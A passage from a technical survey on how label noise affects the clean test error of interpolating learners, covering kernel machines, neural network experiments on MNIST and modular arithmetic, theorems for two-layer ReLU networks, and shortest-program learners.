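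The kernel theory from the last section predicts that this network is tempered, but not with a slope of one. Very wide ReLU networks behave like a kernel machine whose excess squared error on this nine-dimensional surface is about σ²/9. If each prediction of that machine spread its weight over many labels, its clean error would be about 0.003 per cent at p = 0.1 and 1.2 per cent at p = 0.2, compared with 10 and 20 per cent on a line of slope one. Either the trained networks behave very differently from that kernel machine, or each of their predictions depends on only a few labels, as in the one-dimensional Laplace case.

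Mallinar and colleagues credit Nakkiran and Bansal with formalising the observation that classification profiles approach lines with slope one, and say it still lacks a theoretical explanation. Kornowski and colleagues have since proved that clean test error is of order p, the label noise rate, for two-layer networks with one-dimensional inputs. They also observed that noise did less harm as they raised the input dimension.

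### How far the 2022 evidence reaches

A profile is defined in the limit as n grows, which an experiment with finite data can only approximate. The two-class version of CIFAR-10 has 40,000 training images. An error proportional to 1/ln n, like the squared error of the Hilbert kernel, would fall by only a fifth between 5,000 and 40,000 examples, and with three runs per point that decline could easily be mistaken for a plateau. The experiments show that the networks are not benign at practical sample sizes, but they are weaker evidence about the limit.

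Network size also matters. Mallinar and colleagues kept each architecture fixed as n grew, so the number of parameters per example fell. In the ResNet tests of Wen, Teng and Zhang, label noise reduced accuracy less in wider networks. Scaling the network with the data could therefore lower the profile, although Nakkiran and Bansal do not expect even this to make an interpolating network optimal.

Mallinar and colleagues point out that all the data sets were of moderate size. They also left out weight decay, dropout and most data augmentation to make exact fitting easier, which made their networks less accurate than the best of the time. They added the noise uniformly at random, whereas human labellers make more mistakes on ambiguous images, which are also harder for a network to classify. The conjecture predicts the average error under human labelling noise only if the network can distinguish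 the ambiguous images from the rest.

### A curve below the line on MNIST

The most detailed recent figures come from Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST for 200 epochs at six noise levels, with ten random seeds per level. To add noise, they replaced each selected label with a random incorrect one. The table converts their accuracies to clean errors. Its second column gives the error of a rule that copies labels and matches their network's error when no label is wrong.

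| Share of labels wrong | Clean error if copied | Clean error after 200 epochs | Clean error at the best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 21.2% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.4 | 40.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% |
| 0.6 | 60.5% | 57.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.8 | 80.2% | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| 1.0 | 99.8% | 99.5% | – |

The average slope from end to end is 0.98, but the curve is not straight. Clean error rises by 13 points as noise goes from 0 to 20 per cent, and by 23 points as it goes from 40 to 60 per cent. At 20 per cent noise, clean error is almost 7 points below the copying line, and the standard deviation across seeds is only half a point.

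Incomplete fitting explains little of this gap. Although no run with wrong labels reached the researchers' threshold of 99.9 per cent training accuracy, the networks at 20 per cent noise reproduced 97.9 per cent of the wrong labels. Under the conjecture, the clean error should have been at least 17.7 per cent, even after allowing for q = 1.5 per cent and another 0.8 points for the training labels the network missed. This network averages away part of the noise when the noise is light, as the kernel machines did on the same images. The results cover only one training-set size, so the curve might straighten with more data.

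In the last row, every training label is wrong. The network's error was 99.5 per cent, higher than the 90 per cent expected from random guessing, because it had learned which class each image did not belong to. The approximately linear relation therefore continues past the noise level at which the labels carry no information, as it did for the mislabelled airplanes.

### Arithmetic, where noise can stay isolated

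Clean test error departs further from the line when the correct answers follow an exact rule. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add two numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113). They trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs and replaced a chosen share of the training answers with random wrong ones. Networks above a certain width fitted all the wrong answers. Beyond that width, wider networks generally had lower error on new pairs at the same noise level.

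The share of wrong labels therefore does not by itself determine the clean error on this task. That alone need not contradict the conjecture, because wider networks may also learn the task better from correct labels. Liu and Lu found that the weights of each hidden unit oscillate as the input numbers run from 0 to 112, as they do in networks trained on correct answers. When the researchers kept only the strongest frequency in each unit, the network's accuracy on new pairs became nearly perfect, even after training with 80 per cent of the answers wrong. The discarded frequencies mainly reproduced the wrong answers. The network had learned the rule, but the components that fitted the noise also disturbed its output on new pairs.

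Language models can memorise wrong labels with almost no increase in clean test error. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports on models trained on sums such as 3012 + 2473, some of them with wrong answers. By the end of training, all the models reproduced nearly all the training answers, right and wrong, and had near-perfect accuracy on new sums. A learner with slope one would have given wrong answers to new sums as often as the training data did. The models learned to add first. By step 4,000 they gave the correct answer to almost every mislabelled sum, and they memorised the wrong answers only later.

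The results may differ from those on images because a random wrong answer to one sum doesn't suggest a wrong answer to any other. A model that stores it as an isolated exception is no less accurate on other sums. A mislabelled photograph resembles other photographs the network must classify, so fitting it is more likely to change the predictions for them.

### Fine-tuning and learning in context

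For fine-tuned language models, the published comparisons mostly rank methods or kinds of noise without measuring how fast error grows with label noise. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites work by Li and Sen on three model families and three tasks, in which wrong labels did more damage than grammatical or typing errors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that, with 20 to 60 per cent label noise, methods that train only a small number of added parameters are generally more robust than full fine-tuning. The suggested reason is that these methods have less capacity to memorise. If so, they are more robust because they do not fit the training data exactly, and the claim about interpolating learners does not apply to them.

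*Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) comes closer to providing a noise profile. It trains transformers on synthetic data with flipped labels and finds that mean test loss rises with the flip probability. Loss also depends on how confident the predictions are, so this rise does not measure how often the predicted class is wrong.

A transformer can also learn from labelled examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, flipped between 0 and 40 per cent of the labels in such prompts and kept the correct label for the final query. These noise tests used a simplified linear model instead of a full transformer. The model multiplies each example by its label, averages the results, and compares the average with the query through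 a trained matrix W.

The clean error of this model is easy to calculate if W is a multiple of the identity matrix, as the symmetry of the tasks suggests. In one of the researchers' settings, each prompt has 20 examples in 1,000 dimensions, drawn from two normal clusters whose centres lie 6.45 standard deviations from the origin. A mislabelled example's own contribution to the average adds about 52 to the score for the wrong label, while the rest of the prompt subtracts about 25, so the model fits nearly all the wrong labels. Even so, its clean error is about 0.06 per cent at p = 0.1, 1.2 per cent at 0.2, 7 per cent at 0.3 and 24 per cent at 0.4. Most errors come from prompts that happen to contain many more flips than average. The curve is far from a straight line. It resembles those for maximum-margin classifiers, because both methods add up labelled inputs that are nearly orthogonal.

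### Does early stopping still help?

In the 2022 experiments, the harm from flipped labels appeared late in training. On SVHN, Mallinar and colleagues used cross-validation to choose when to stop training the Wide ResNet, and its clean error then approached zero as n grew. Choosing the epoch does not require clean labels. When labels are flipped uniformly with probability below 1/2, error on noisy labels rises whenever clean error does, so both are lowest at the same epoch, apart from sampling error.

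They also followed a single regression network through training. The correct target was 1 everywhere, and the noise had variance 1. Test error quickly approached the optimum. Once the training error fell below the noise variance, the network had to be fitting noise, and from then on its test error rose until it settled at a higher value. The MNIST table shows the same sequence in classification. At 20 per cent noise, Baygorrea and Gomes found that clean error was lowest, at 2.7 per cent, after about six epochs, and that memorisation began around epoch 11.

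In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) hypothesize that large, deep image networks with competitive test performance do not benefit from early stopping, even when much of the label noise is irreducible. This seems to conflict with the results above. They trained networks to distinguish 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs, and added 1,400 photographs of automobiles randomly labeled "cat" or "dog". In small or shallow networks, test error on cats and dogs eventually rose as the network fitted the automobiles. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted every automobile.

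Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture predicts this outcome. Automobiles are easy to tell from cats and dogs, so the network should reproduce the noise only on automobiles. The test set contained no automobiles, so the main experiment is compatible with a slope of one and gives little evidence about noise within the tested classes.

In a control experiment for that case, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová replaced the automobiles with 1,400 cats and dogs whose labels they randomised, which makes about 10 per cent of all labels wrong. At the two larger of three network sizes, the deeper networks again reached their lowest average test error after fitting all the random labels. Test error rose less afterwards than in the shallow networks, although some architectures still showed a visible gap from their best test error. With cross-entropy loss and data augmentation, all five architectures stayed close to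 their best.

Early stopping is less useful on this task than on SVHN for two reasons. First, cats and dogs are hard to distinguish with a few thousand small images, and copying noise adds less error on a hard task. If a network would have a clean error of 20 per cent with correct labels, copying noise at p = 0.1 would add only 6 points, compared with nearly 10 on an easy task. Second, a network that is still learning from correct labels while it fits the random ones may gain as much as it loses. The SVHN network had learned its task almost perfectly before it began to fit the noise, so further training could only do harm. Because that network was large, deep and convolutional, the SVHN result is a counterexample to the hypothesis in its general form. A narrower version, for hard tasks with limited data, is consistent with both studies.

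Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also show that interpolation can be the best stopping point in a solvable kernel model. Each label follows a linear rule, except for a randomised fraction ε. When n and d grow in proportion, a smooth kernel reduces to a linear part of strength μ₁² plus a constant μ∗² that counts only when its two inputs are identical. As in the last section, such a constant acts like a ridge penalty on new inputs. Test error falls all the way to interpolation exactly when

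μ₁/μ∗ ≤ 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

The threshold is 0.83 at ε = 0.2 and 0.44 at ε = 0.5, whatever the ratio of n to d. Noisier labels therefore require a larger constant relative to the linear part. At the threshold, the interpolating machine has a lower test error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time.

Label noise raises the clean error of even the best kernel. With five training examples per dimension, their formula gives this kernel a clean error of 11.3 per cent at ε = 0, 16.8 per cent at ε = 0.2 and 22.8 per cent at ε = 0.4. In terms of p, the slope is nearly constant over this range, between 0.5 and 0.6, even though stopping early would not lower the error.

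## Two-layer ReLU networks: linear in one dimension, benign in many

In the last section's experiments, the clean error of trained networks matched the noise rate p in some cases and was far below it in others, but no proof explained why. Kornowski and colleagues proved theorems about networks with one hidden layer on the simplest of those tasks, in which every input has the same correct label. With one-dimensional inputs, clean error is proportional to p up to constant factors, provided that training ends at a suitable minimum. When the input dimension d exceeds the order of n², clean error is close to zero for every p below some constant.

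### The task and the margin problem

The correct label is +1 everywhere, and noise flips each training label to −1 with probability p below 1/2. The network computes

f(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_m max(0, w_m·x + b_m).

Each of the m hidden units has input weights w, a bias b and an output weight v. The clean error is the share of inputs where f(x) is zero or negative. With one-dimensional inputs, the graph of f is made of connected straight segments, and its slope changes where a unit switches on or off.

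The theory assumes training on the logistic loss with infinitely small steps. As with linear classifiers, once the network fits every label, the weights keep growing while their direction settles. Let θ be the list of all weights and biases. Two papers from 2020, one by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li and the other by Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, proved that the direction of θ converges to that of a stationary point of the margin problem:

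minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

A stationary point here satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These require θ to be a weighted sum of the vectors yᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output at xᵢ with respect to θ. The weights cannot be negative, and only examples with yᵢf(xᵢ) = 1 can have positive weights. To first order, no small change in θ then lowers the norm without breaking a constraint.

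For a linear classifier, the only KKT point is the maximum-margin classifier. A network can have many KKT points, and some are not local minima, because first-order conditions can also hold at saddle points. At a local minimum, every nearby θ that satisfies the constraints has at least as large a norm. Gradient flow is only guaranteed to approach a KKT point, so a theorem about local minima may not cover every trained network.

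### Any KKT point: between p⁵ and √p

In one dimension, Kornowski and colleagues draw the inputs uniformly between 0 and 1 and prove that the expected clean error at any KKT point is at least cp⁵ and at most C√p, where c and C are unspecified constants. For a single training sample, the bounds loosen by a term of order √(log n/n). They hold for any width m at which the network fits the data. Without the constants, the bounds at p = 0.1 are 0.00001 and 0.32.

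The lower bound comes from runs of five neighbouring training inputs that all have wrong labels. Itay Safran, Gal Vardi and Jason Lee showed that, at a KKT point, the slope of f increases at no more than two places within such a run. If f reached zero in all four gaps between the five inputs, it would have to fall to −1 and rise again at each of the three middle inputs, which requires three increases in slope. So f is negative throughout at least one gap. Five given neighbours all have wrong labels with probability p⁵, and a typical gap has length of order 1/n. Summing over about n/5 separate groups of five gives a clean error of at least order p⁵.

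The proof of the upper bound uses the classical bound √(V/n) on the gap between training and test error, which is informative here because the VC dimension V is much smaller than n when p is small. Two neighbouring labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so a network with about 2p(1 − p)n units, one for each change of label, can fit the sample. Safran and colleagues proved that every KKT network, however wide, belongs to a class whose VC dimension V is at most a constant times that number of units. So V is at most of order pn, and the noisy error is at most of order √p. The clean error is at most twice the noisy error, because more than half of the test labels are correct.

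A standard version of the classical bound for predictors that make no training errors avoids the square root. It has order (V/n)log(n/V), which here becomes p log(1/p). At p = 0.01, ignoring constants, this gives 0.046 instead of 0.1. The main remaining uncertainty is whether some KKT points have a clean error far below p.

### Local minima: a slope of one for small p

For local minima, Kornowski and colleagues prove that the expected clean error lies between p/8 and 2p for large samples.

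In a row of training inputs labelled +, +, −, +, +, the − is the wrong label. At a local minimum, f stays at or above zero between neighbours labelled +1. At the mislabelled input f equals −1, then rises linearly to exactly +1 at the next input. It crosses zero at the midpoint of that gap, so the network misclassifies half of the gap.

The climb is straight because a steeper slope requires a larger norm. If the graph bent inside the gap, some part of it would be steeper than necessary, and a steeper segment needs sharper bends at its ends. Slightly weakening one unit and adjusting another would then lower the norm while still fitting every label, which is impossible at a local minimum. The published proof adjusts pairs of units that are active on the same side of their bends. It does not cover pairs that are active on opposite sides, so the argument needs some repair for general networks.

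The training point just to the left of a new input has a wrong label, and that point's two neighbours have correct ones, with probability p(1 − p)². This is at least p/4 for p below 1/2, and half of it gives the lower bound p/8. For the upper bound, the network can misclassify a new input only if at least one of the two training points next to it has a wrong label, which has probability at most 2p.

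These bounds differ by a factor of 16, but the geometry gives the slope for small p. The proof straightens the function only in the gap to the right of an isolated wrong label. A mirrored adjustment straightens it in the gap to the left, so the wrong label causes errors on half of each gap. Together, the two halves cover about 1/n of the interval on average. About pn labels are wrong, and nearly all of them are isolated when p is small, so the clean error is about p.

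Around an isolated wrong label, the network makes the same mistakes as the nearest-neighbour rule. The result is less exact at higher noise because more of the wrong labels are not isolated. The gaps next to those labels take up 3p² − 2p³ of the interval, and the argument doesn't determine how much of that the network misclassifies. Clean error therefore lies between p(1 − p)² and p + p² − p³, which is 4.5 to 5.2 per cent at p = 0.05, 8.1 to 10.9 per cent at p = 0.1, and 12.8 to 23.2 per cent at p = 0.2.

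### High dimension: the output at the centre of the sphere

For high-dimensional data, Kornowski and colleagues draw the inputs uniformly from the unit sphere. Independent inputs are then nearly orthogonal, with inner products of order 1/√d. At a KKT point each w is a weighted sum of training inputs, so a new input is nearly orthogonal to every w as well. The network's output there is close to

f(0) = v₁ max(0, b₁) + … + v_m max(0, b_m),

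which is its output at the centre of the sphere and depends only on the biases and output weights. If f(0) is clearly positive, the network classifies almost every new input correctly, even though it fits all the wrong labels.

The proof compares the norm needed with and without a positive f(0). If f(0) is at most 1/2, the input weights must raise the output by at least 1/2 at each of the roughly (1 − p)n correctly labelled inputs. These inputs are nearly orthogonal, so raising the output at one barely raises it at the others, and ‖θ‖² must therefore be at least a constant times √((1 − p)n).

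The alternative is to make the output positive everywhere and correct it at the wrong labels. Let s be the sum of the wrongly labelled training inputs, and take

f(x) = 2 max(0, 1 − s·x) − 2 max(0, s·x).

At a wrongly labelled input, s·x is close to 1 and the output is close to −2. At the other training inputs and at almost all new ones, s·x is close to 0 and the output is close to 2. With suitably scaled weights, ‖θ‖² is at most 9 times the square root of the number of wrong labels, or about 9√(pn). For small p this bound is much less than √((1 − p)n), so a network whose norm is near the minimum must have a positive f(0).

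The theorem guarantees a clean error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, under four conditions. The noise p must be below a constant, and n must be at least a constant times log(1/δ)/p. The dimension d must be at least a constant times n² log(n/ε) log(n/δ). Training must reach a KKT point whose squared norm is at most c/√p times the smallest possible, for some constant c.

For any fixed n, this bound on clean error falls exponentially as d grows, and it does not depend on p. In this respect it resembles Chatterji and Long's bound for linear classifiers. With n = 500 and ε = δ = 0.01, the required dimension would be about 29 million even if the unknown constant were 1.

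A second theorem covers every KKT point, whether or not its norm is near the minimum, but it assumes that the output weights are fixed at +1 and −1 in equal numbers. It also requires p to be below a constant divided by m², and d to be at least of order n⁴m⁴, up to logarithms. If the constant were 1, the theorem would cover a network with 1,000 units only if fewer than one label in a million were wrong. Kornowski and colleagues attribute this dependence on width to a technical limitation of their proof.

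The later paper *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (Karhadkar, George and colleagues, 2024) lowers the required dimension d to a sufficiently large multiple of n, on a different task. The inputs form two clusters, one per class, and a share γ of each input's squared length lies along the direction that separates the clusters. The networks use leaky ReLU units, which output a small multiple of a negative input instead of zero. With k wrong training labels, overfitting is benign when γ is at least of order 1/k, but the clean error is at least 1/8 when γ is at most of order 1/d.

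If d stays a fixed multiple of n and a fixed share of the labels is wrong, some clean error remains, at least for the linear classifiers that Wen, Teng and Zhang studied.

### Networks without biases

Both theorems of Kornowski and colleagues depend on the biases, so the team also examined networks without biases. Such a network always has f(0) = 0, and its output on new inputs must come from the input weights alone.

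With two hidden units, overfitting is catastrophic if the sample contains even one wrong label. To fit that label, at least one unit must have a negative output weight. The other unit is inactive on half of the sphere, so the network's output there is zero or negative, and the clean error is at least 1/2.

They state that any network of width m without biases has a clean error of at least 2^(−m). This is false as stated. The proof assumes that the half-spheres where different units are inactive always overlap, but two units with opposite weights w and −w are both inactive only where w·x = 0. Their sum is |w·x|, which is positive almost everywhere. If w is orthogonal to all the wrongly labelled inputs, a third unit can fit the wrong labels, and making w large then brings the clean error as close to zero as desired. A low clean error therefore doesn't require biases, although this construction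 needs large weights, which norm minimisation works against.

With any number of units, if the training inputs are exactly orthogonal and k of them have wrong labels, some KKT point has a clean error of at least 1/2 − 2^(−k). In the construction, one unit with a positive output weight points towards the sum of all the correctly labelled inputs, and each wrong label has its own negative unit. On half of the sphere, the positive unit is inactive and can't offset the negative ones. With ten wrong labels, the clean error is at least 49.9 per cent. This doesn't imply that training usually ends at this point, but a proof of benign overfitting without biases would have to exclude it.

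### From a line to a curve to nearly zero

The theorems don't cover dimensions between 1 and about n², which Kornowski and colleagues explored by experiment. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on 500 or 2,000 points from spheres of various dimensions, with p from 0.05 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05. Each run lasted 20,000 passes through the data, and they averaged ten runs per setting. Every network fitted all its training labels, and training five times longer didn't change the results.

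When d was small compared with n, clean error was nearly linear in p. As d rose, the curve moved gradually down towards zero. Overfitting looked benign at dimensions far below the n² that the theorem requires. With 500 points, increasing the width from 50 to 3,000 units barely changed the curve in 250, 2,000 or 10,000 dimensions, and adding another layer also made little difference.

As the dimension grew, light noise became harmless before heavier noise did. Near p = 0.5, clean error stayed well above zero even in the highest dimensions tested. Clean error plotted against p must curve somewhat, because it is nearly zero at light noise but has to reach 1/2 at p = 1/2.

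A linear rule with a bias shows roughly how clean error changes with label noise. Its minimum-norm fit has a bias of about 1 − 2p and spreads its weights over many labels, so the earlier formula for regression with spread weights approximates its clean error, with F = n/(d − n − 1). The table shows this approximation for 500 examples, not the networks' measured errors.

| Flip probability p | Linear rule, d = 2,000 | Linear rule, d = 10,000 |
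|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02% | below 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | below 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 9.7% | 0.05% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 2.9% |
| 0.4 | 36% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

The experiments vary d with n fixed, but a noise profile describes what happens as n grows in a fixed dimension. Adding data then lowers d/n, which in these experiments moves the error curve back towards a straight line. A network that looks benign with 500 examples in 10,000 dimensions may therefore not stay benign with a million examples.

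### Regression in one dimension: the loss decides

In regression, the network's value between training inputs matters, not just its sign. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) studies the smallest-norm network that fits noisy targets exactly, for inputs between 0 and 1. The network includes a linear term that does not count towards the norm.

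Joining neighbouring points with straight lines would give tempered overfitting, but the minimum-norm network uses fewer bends. Where the joined lines would bend the same way at two successive points, the network can instead extend the lines on either side of the gap between those points until they meet, which produces a spike beyond both targets. The spike's height is proportional to the length of the gap divided by the length of the longer neighbouring gap.

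Two neighbouring gaps are both shorter than t times the average gap with probability about t². The probability that a spike is higher than h therefore falls like 1/h², so the average of spike height raised to the power r is finite only for r below 2. Joshi and colleagues measure test risk as the average of |f(x) − y|^r. For 1 ≤ r < 2, they prove that the risk is at most a constant times 1/(2 − r) times the risk of the true function, with a matching lower bound for normally distributed noise. Overfitting is therefore tempered for these losses, which include absolute error. For r ≥ 2, which includes squared error, the risk tends to infinity.

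With squared error, the divergence should be slow, because the tail of h² falls like 1/h² and the average of n such values typically grows only like ln n. Going from a thousand to a million examples would then roughly double the error, which could look like a plateau in an experiment.

The result also depends on whether risk is averaged over training samples and on how the inputs are spaced. Beyond the outermost training inputs, the network continues its last line segment, which is extremely steep if the last two inputs are close together. The expected risk over training samples is therefore infinite even for absolute error, although the risk for a typical sample is finite. Mallinar and colleagues define their regimes by expected risk, so they would count this case as catastrophic. On an evenly spaced grid, spikes at most double the height of the graph, and overfitting is tempered for every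 r.

None of this affects classification. With labels +1 and −1, the characterisation by Joshi and colleagues implies that the minimum-norm network is straight between neighbours with different labels, and that any overshoot between neighbours with the same label is away from zero. Except at the two ends of the interval, it therefore predicts the same labels as the nearest-neighbour rule, and its clean error tends to exactly p, which is the line of slope one. The same network is still catastrophic in regression, because two wrong labels in a row produce the same kind of spike and its squared error diverges.

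In regression, gradient descent might not reach a network that fits noisy data exactly. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) gives a one-dimensional example with noisy targets in which no interpolating function is stable under gradient descent with a fixed step size, once the number of training samples passes a threshold. Larger steps lead to smoother functions that do not fit the noise. This limit does not apply to the theorems of Kornowski and colleagues, which assume infinitely small steps, and their classification experiments reached an exact fit with a learning rate of 0.1.

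### Fixed dimensions above one

Kornowski and colleagues listed the case of any fixed dimension above one as an open problem. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) proves that, for regression, overfitting can be benign in every fixed dimension of two or more. The inputs are uniform on the sphere, and gradient flow trains all the hidden weights and biases on squared error.

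This result depends on the initial weights. A small share of the hidden units start with random normal weights and respond to large regions of the sphere. The rest each start out active only on a tiny cap around a random point, and the caps shrink as n grows. With high probability, the training inputs are far enough apart that each unit in this second group affects at most one of them. The first group then learns approximately what ridge regression would, and the second adds narrow spikes that fit the remaining noise. This is a trained version of the combined kernels described earlier, which add a very narrow kernel to a smooth one.

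The excess squared error tends to zero for any noise with bounded targets, so in the limit it does not grow with the noise variance. The theorem also covers labels of +1 and −1 that are flipped with probability p. The best prediction in squared error is then 1 − 2p times the correct label, so a prediction with the wrong sign differs from the best one by at least 1 − 2p. The clean error is therefore at most the excess squared error divided by (1 − 2p)², which tends to zero for every p below 1/2.

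The guarantee requires unrealistic resources. In three dimensions, the proof's stated rate requires a width that grows like n^10 up to logarithmic factors, or about 10^30 units for 1,000 examples, ignoring constants, and the training time grows like n³. Park and colleagues calculated the behaviour of the network's infinitely wide limit in three dimensions instead of training such a network. As n rose from 250 to 4,000, the average excess error fell from 14.3 to 0.55 per cent of the noise variance.

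Very wide ReLU networks with standard initial weights behave like the neural tangent kernel, for which theory predicts tempered overfitting in fixed dimension. A proof that ReLU networks are tempered in fixed dimension would therefore need an assumption about how training starts. Park and colleagues leave open whether training can produce such local units by itself from initial weights that do not depend on n. Their theorem also doesn't settle the original question about margin maximisation, because it concerns training with squared error where the weights stay close to their initial values.

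## Shortest-description rules and randomly drawn networks

In the last section, the harm from label noise depended on which of many interpolating networks training reached. Some learners avoid this uncertainty because a rule, rather than the search method, determines which predictor they choose from all those that fit the data. Three such rules choose the shortest program, the smallest binary-weight network, or a random binary-weight network that fits the data. For all three, clean error tends to exactly p under uniform random noise.

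### The shortest program that fits every label

Manoj and Srebro study a learner that returns the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that reproduces every training label. The inputs are strings of bits, and program length is also measured in bits. The learner is a mathematical ideal, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in general.

The rule is an extreme form of the minimum description length principle. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes the usual form, which minimises the length of a theory plus the length of the data when described with the theory's help. A theory may then get some labels wrong, but this makes the description of the data longer. Manoj and Srebro require the program itself to reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones.

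### What the wrong labels cost

A program can fit noisy labels by computing the correct rule and reversing its answer on the wrongly labelled inputs, which it must be able to identify. With 10,000 random inputs and p = 0.1, distinguishing each input from the others takes about 27 bits, so listing the 1,000 wrongly labelled ones takes about 27,000 bits. Such a program would almost never be wrong on a new input, but it is far from the shortest one that fits the data.

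Storing only the pattern of mistakes is much cheaper. The number of ways to choose pn wrong labels among n is about 2^(nH(p)), where

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

is the binary entropy. Writing down one of these patterns takes about nH(p) bits, or 4,690 bits in the example.

The program must also connect the pattern to the inputs without storing them. Manoj and Srebro do this with a long numbered list of functions, each of which assigns every possible input a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise. Any one function matches the whole pattern of mistakes with probability 2^(−nH(p)). A list somewhat longer than 2^(nH(p)) can therefore contain a match for every possible pattern, and the program only has to store the position of the right function. It doesn't have to store the list, because a short piece of code can search for the first list that works. This search takes extremely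 long, but running time doesn't add to the description length.

The matching function has no information about new inputs, so it reverses the correct answer on a share p of them, which gives this program a clean error of p.

Programs with lower clean error exist, but they are longer. If the functions on the list output 1 with probability c instead of p, the clean error is c and the position takes about

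n × [p log₂(1/c) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − c))] bits.

This expression is smallest when c = p. The table gives its value for n = 10,000 and p = 0.1.

| Clean error c | Bits needed to fit the labels |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5,220 |
| 10% | 4,690 |
| 1% | 6,770 |
| 0.1% | 9,980 |

Manoj and Srebro prove that any interpolating learner with an average clean error of c needs programs at least this long on average. An interpolating program disagrees with the correct rule on a share p of the training inputs. If it disagrees at a different rate on other inputs, it contains information about which inputs were in the training set, and that information takes extra bits. The shortest program has almost no extra bits, so its clean error must be close to p.

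The table also shows how much the result depends on choosing the shortest program. A program a little over twice the minimum length can have a clean error of 0.1 per cent instead of 10. The expression grows without limit as c tends to zero, so no fixed number of bits per example is enough for benign overfitting.

### A cap on error for any kind of noise

Another counting argument bounds the noisy test error even when mistakes depend on the input. A program with noisy error L fits n random examples with probability (1 − L)^n, and there are at most about 2^ℓ programs of length ℓ or less. If 2^ℓ(1 − L)^n is tiny, then probably no program that short with an error of L or more fits the data. Setting ℓ to nH(p) gives a cap of

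1 − 2^(−H(p)),

which is below 1/2 for every p below 1/2.

The example has about 2^4,690 programs to consider. A program with a noisy error of 0.3 fits all 10,000 labels with probability 2^(−5,146), so the chance that any such program fits them all is at most about 2^(−456).

Many information-theoretic bounds control the square of the gap between training and test error. Nikolaou points out that a well-known bound of this type never tends to zero for interpolating learners. With classification error, it is at least 0.40 at p = 0.1 and 0.50 at p = 0.2, where it no longer rules out guessing. Manoj and Srebro's upper bound is lower, at 0.28 and 0.39 for the same noise levels.

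### The two theorems and their values

Let b be the number of leading bits needed to tell the training inputs apart. For labels flipped independently with probability p, Manoj and Srebro prove that

|expected noisy error − 2p(1 − p)| ≤ constant × (R + √(pR)),

where R is the length of the correct rule plus log(nb), all divided by n. For any source of data, and any program h chosen for comparison, they prove that

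expected noisy error ≤ 1 − 2^(−H(L)) + constant × (length of h + log(nb))/n,

where L is the noisy error of h. If h is the correct rule, L is the overall share of wrong labels, p. The remainder terms vanish as n grows unless b is exponentially large in n.

| Share wrong, p | Clean error, random flips | Noisy error, random flips | Cap on noisy error, any noise | Cap divided by p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
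| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.79% | 7.9 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.98% | 5.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 27.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 32% | 39.4% | 2.0 |

The theorem for random flips bounds the noisy error from both sides, so 2p(1 − p) is its exact limit. The proof first shows that the clean error tends to p, so in the limit clean error is exactly linear in label noise, with slope one and no logarithmic factor.

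The cap for general noise is only an upper bound. For small p it is close to p ln(1/p) + p, which exceeds any fixed multiple of p once p is small enough. The cap applies to noisy error, and the identity relating noisy and clean error doesn't hold when the noise depends on the input. Adding p to the cap gives an upper bound on clean error, because whenever a prediction differs from the correct label, either it differs from the noisy label or the noisy label is wrong. This bound is 6.4 per cent at p = 0.01 and 38 per cent at p = 0.1.

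Manoj and Srebro don't know whether the shortest program ever has a noisy error above 2p(1 − p). They show that neither step of their proof can be improved separately, but a proof that uses more specific properties of the shortest program might give a lower cap. They expect the noisy error not to exceed 2p(1 − p) when a program can compute the flip rate at each input. In one of their examples, labels are always correct on one part of the input space and flipped with a fixed probability on the rest. If a quarter of inputs have noisy labels, with flip probability 0.4, then the average flip rate p is 0.1 and the limiting noisy error is 0.12, below the 0.18 given by 2p(1 − p). The clean error still tends to p.

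If the mistakes follow a simple rule, the learner can adopt that rule. Suppose someone mislabels every input that begins with four zeros, which is one random input in 16. The shortest program soon includes this exception. Its noisy error then tends to zero, and its clean error tends to 1/16, which is again p.

### How well the third citation supports the claim

For uniform random flips, only Manoj and Srebro's work, of the three cited, fully supports the linear claim of Kornowski and colleagues. The kernel experiments measured much smaller slopes, and Chatterji and Long's bound doesn't depend on p. For noise that depends on the input, the general theorem does not establish a linear relation.

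The support is also narrow because nobody can run the learner. But the finite-sample theorem shows that the expected clean error gets close to its limit at realistic sample sizes. If the correct rule and all the fixed code take 1,000 bits, then with a million examples and p = 0.1 the expected clean error must lie between about 8.9 and 11.2 per cent.

### The description language decides the regime

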